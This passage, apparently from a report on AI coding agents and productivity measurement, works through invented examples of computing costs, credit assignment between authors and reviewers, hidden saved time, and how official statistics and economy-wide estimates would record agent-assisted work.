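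DORA and Faros disagree about whether good engineering practice protects a firm. DORA concludes that AI magnifies existing strengths and weaknesses, while Faros finds the same deterioration in strong and weak organisations and argues that surveys detect such problems late. Records are better than opinions for counting incidents, but they don't make up for a missing comparison group. I give more weight to the study by He and colleagues, even though it covers one company, because it compares developers in the same month and its data come from a firm that had no say in the results. All three sources report that output rose, and both sets of records show that review is under growing strain.

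### The cost of running agents

Labour productivity ignores what the agents cost. A developer who switches to a model that is ten times as expensive and finishes one more change looks more productive. Multifactor productivity corrects this by dividing output by a combination of labour and other inputs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now calls it total factor productivity. Official versions weight the growth of each input by its share of costs, but for one day it is enough to convert the computing bill into hours of labour:

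multifactor productivity = output ÷ (hours of labour + computing cost ÷ hourly cost of labour)

With labour at $100 an hour, $240 of computing counts as 2.4 hours.

| Inputs on the invented day | Calculation | Productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's hours only | 18 ÷ 8 | 2.25 |
| Plus $240 of computing | 18 ÷ 10.4 | 1.73 |
| Plus $600 of computing | 18 ÷ 14 | 1.29 |
| Plus $240 of computing and 2 hours of colleagues' review | 18 ÷ 12.4 | 1.45 |

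The $600 is close to what OpenAI's median researcher uses in a day. If computing cost $1,000, or if it cost $800 and review took two hours, the work would cost as much as it would have without agents.

Most teams probably spend far less. At the company with the doubling goal, spending on its main coding agent reached $856 per developer per month, or about $19 for each pull request. At $100 an hour, $19 buys less than 12 minutes of someone's time, so a 15-minute review by a colleague would cost more than the computing.

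A manager should not choose the computing budget by maximising this ratio. Raising the invented developer's computing bill from $240 to $600 pays for itself if it adds more than 3.6 standard hours of output, but multifactor productivity falls unless it adds at least 6.2. If the gain is between 3.6 and 6.2 hours, the firm is better off even though its average productivity falls.

### Who gets the credit

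Once a team has worked out what a change is worth and what it cost, managers may want to divide the credit among the people who worked on it. One person may have specified the change, another may have reviewed it, and a third may maintain it for years.

| Who receives the credit | What this encourages | What people may neglect |
|---|---|---|
| The person who specified the work | Choosing useful tasks and briefing agents well, but also opening as many sessions as possible | Checking the result, since a colleague will do it |
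| The person who reviewed it | Careful reading if somebody checks the reviews, quick approvals if somebody only counts them | Starting difficult work |
| The person who owns it afterwards | Code that lasts and that its owner can explain | Risky tasks, and old code that nobody wants to inherit |

Many firms in effect use the first rule, because pull requests carry their author's name. Some developers interviewed by Newman and colleagues thought performance reviews favoured counts of merged work. One described coaching a colleague's agent through review comments and concluded there was now "zero responsibility on the authors."

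A team could try to fix this by moving credit from author to reviewer. If the invented developer's colleagues received one standard hour for each hour of review, they would get 2 of the day's 18 and the developer would keep 16. But six hours with agents produce 16 standard hours, so a colleague earns about 2.7 an hour by running agents and only 1 by reviewing. Anyone who cares about their score will avoid reviews. To make the two equally attractive, the team would have to give 2 standard hours of credit for each hour of review, which would transfer 4 in total and leave the developer with 14. Authors would then have a strong reason to check their work before sending it for review, but reviewers would have a reason to work slowly.

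The third rule seems best for promotion, because that decision can wait months for evidence of which changes lasted. The rule works only if each change has a named owner who accepted that responsibility, and such ownership is becoming less certain. The study of GitHub's AI reviewer found signs that ownership became less clear as contributors left more of the work to agents. Basing bonuses on the whole team's result avoids most of the bargaining over who did what.

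How a firm uses these figures also affects whether it can collect them. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs. Only 7% directly benefited employees, and 1% gave them more rest.

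Under those conditions, workers have little reason to report the time they save. One executive found that staff kept quiet about saving ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Managers elsewhere used AI-written reports on workloads and error rates to ask employees why they had slowed down. Trattner argues in *The question behind AI panic* (2026) that people may also hide their gains out of fear, if working faster makes them look replaceable.

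The interviews also show that AI use can create extra work for colleagues outside software teams. Interviewees spoke of "Claude grenades," long AI-written messages that take seconds to send and many minutes to decipher. An email that takes each of 30 recipients ten minutes to decipher uses five hours of the firm's time, none of which appears in the sender's productivity record. Faisal reports in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) that some firms had responded to such bottlenecks by moving people to tasks that models can't do, including code review.

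Anthropic chose the companies for variety, and all are its customers, so the percentages don't describe employers in general. The incentive to hide saved time is still plausible, since it doesn't depend on which AI product people use.

### How official statistics would record the day

Official productivity figures count only the hours people work, so they would leave out the 9.6 hours worked by the hypothetical developer's agents. They would include the computing the agents used, but where it appears would depend on how the firm obtained it.

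An AI service that a firm buys and uses up in making its own product is an intermediate input, like flour in a bakery. GDP is the sum of every firm's value added, which is its output minus its intermediate inputs. Without that subtraction, the AI company's sales would count twice, once on their own and once within the price of the firm's product. If the firm bought its own computers to run the agents, statisticians would count them as investment and would not subtract their cost.

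Suppose customers pay $100 for each standard hour. The day's output then sells for $1,800. A day without agents would bring in $800, or $100 per hour worked.

| How statisticians treat the day | Calculation | Output per hour | Compared with no agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sold, purchases not subtracted | $1,800 ÷ 8 | $225 | 2.25 |
| Software sold, AI services subtracted | ($1,800 − $240) ÷ 8 | $195 | 1.95 |
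| Software for the firm's own use, valued at cost | ($1,040 − $240) ÷ 8 | $100 | 1.00 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses something like the first method for single industries, counting what an industry sells to others without subtracting the services it buys. For the business sector, it uses value added, as in the second row. An industry's gain could therefore look larger than its contribution to the economy, even if both figures are correct.

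In the last row, the gain disappears. Software that a firm writes for itself has no price, so statisticians generally value it at what it cost to make, which is mostly developers' pay. Eight hours of labour and $240 of computing then count as $1,040 of output, no matter how much the developer finished. Unless statisticians also adjust for developers' rising efficiency, the agents seem to have contributed nothing. Much of the extra work that agents make possible is of this kind, such as convenient internal tools. Some of the benefit may show up later, if those tools help the firm produce more of what it sells.

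Quality improvements create a similar problem. If the team uses its agents to make a product more reliable and keeps the price the same, sales don't change, and the improvement counts only if statisticians adjust their price index for it. When an AI company replaces a model with a better one at the same price, its customers may finish more work with what looks like the same input. Statisticians would then attribute the AI company's progress to its customers.

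An employer's payroll won't show the time a salaried developer spends prompting agents in the evening, and a household survey will show it only if people report it. If the invented developer worked one unrecorded hour in the evening, the true figure would be 2.0 instead of 2.25.

Hidden work raises the level of measured productivity, but it overstates growth only when the amount of hidden work increases. At the company with the doubling goal, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. If activity is a fair guide to hours and nobody recorded that time, the recorded share of hours fell from 93% to 89%, and a true productivity gain of 100% would have been measured as 109%.

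Workers who finish early but report their full hours make productivity look lower than it is. Someone who finishes a 40-hour job in 30 hours and reports 40 has raised their true output per hour by a third, but the statistics show no change. Workers who underreport their hours distort the figures in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which kind of misreporting is more common.

### From one developer to the economy

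Few workers resemble the invented developer. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work*. Among those with jobs, 55% did not use AI regularly. The 9% who said it saved them at least eight hours a week accounted for more than half of all hours saved. Respondents reported these savings from memory, so the concentration is more credible than the number of hours, though a few people exaggerating could explain part of the concentration.

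*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative US survey in which generative AI had reached many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers used it. Economists sometimes estimate AI's effect by listing the tasks it could help with and assuming that everyone who does them will benefit, and this finding is a reason to be careful with that approach. People who do nearly the same job differ widely in their use of AI, and volunteers for a study of parallel agents are probably among the keenest users.

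For a rough idea of scale, suppose that people like the invented developer work 2% of all hours, everyone else works as before, and an hour of unaided work is equally valuable in every job:

gain for the economy = share of hours × (productivity factor − 1)

The economy gains 2.5% with a factor of 2.25, but 0.9% with 1.45, the factor after accounting for computing and review. The choice of factor changes the estimated gain almost threefold, and neither estimate accounts for whether customers wanted the extra software.
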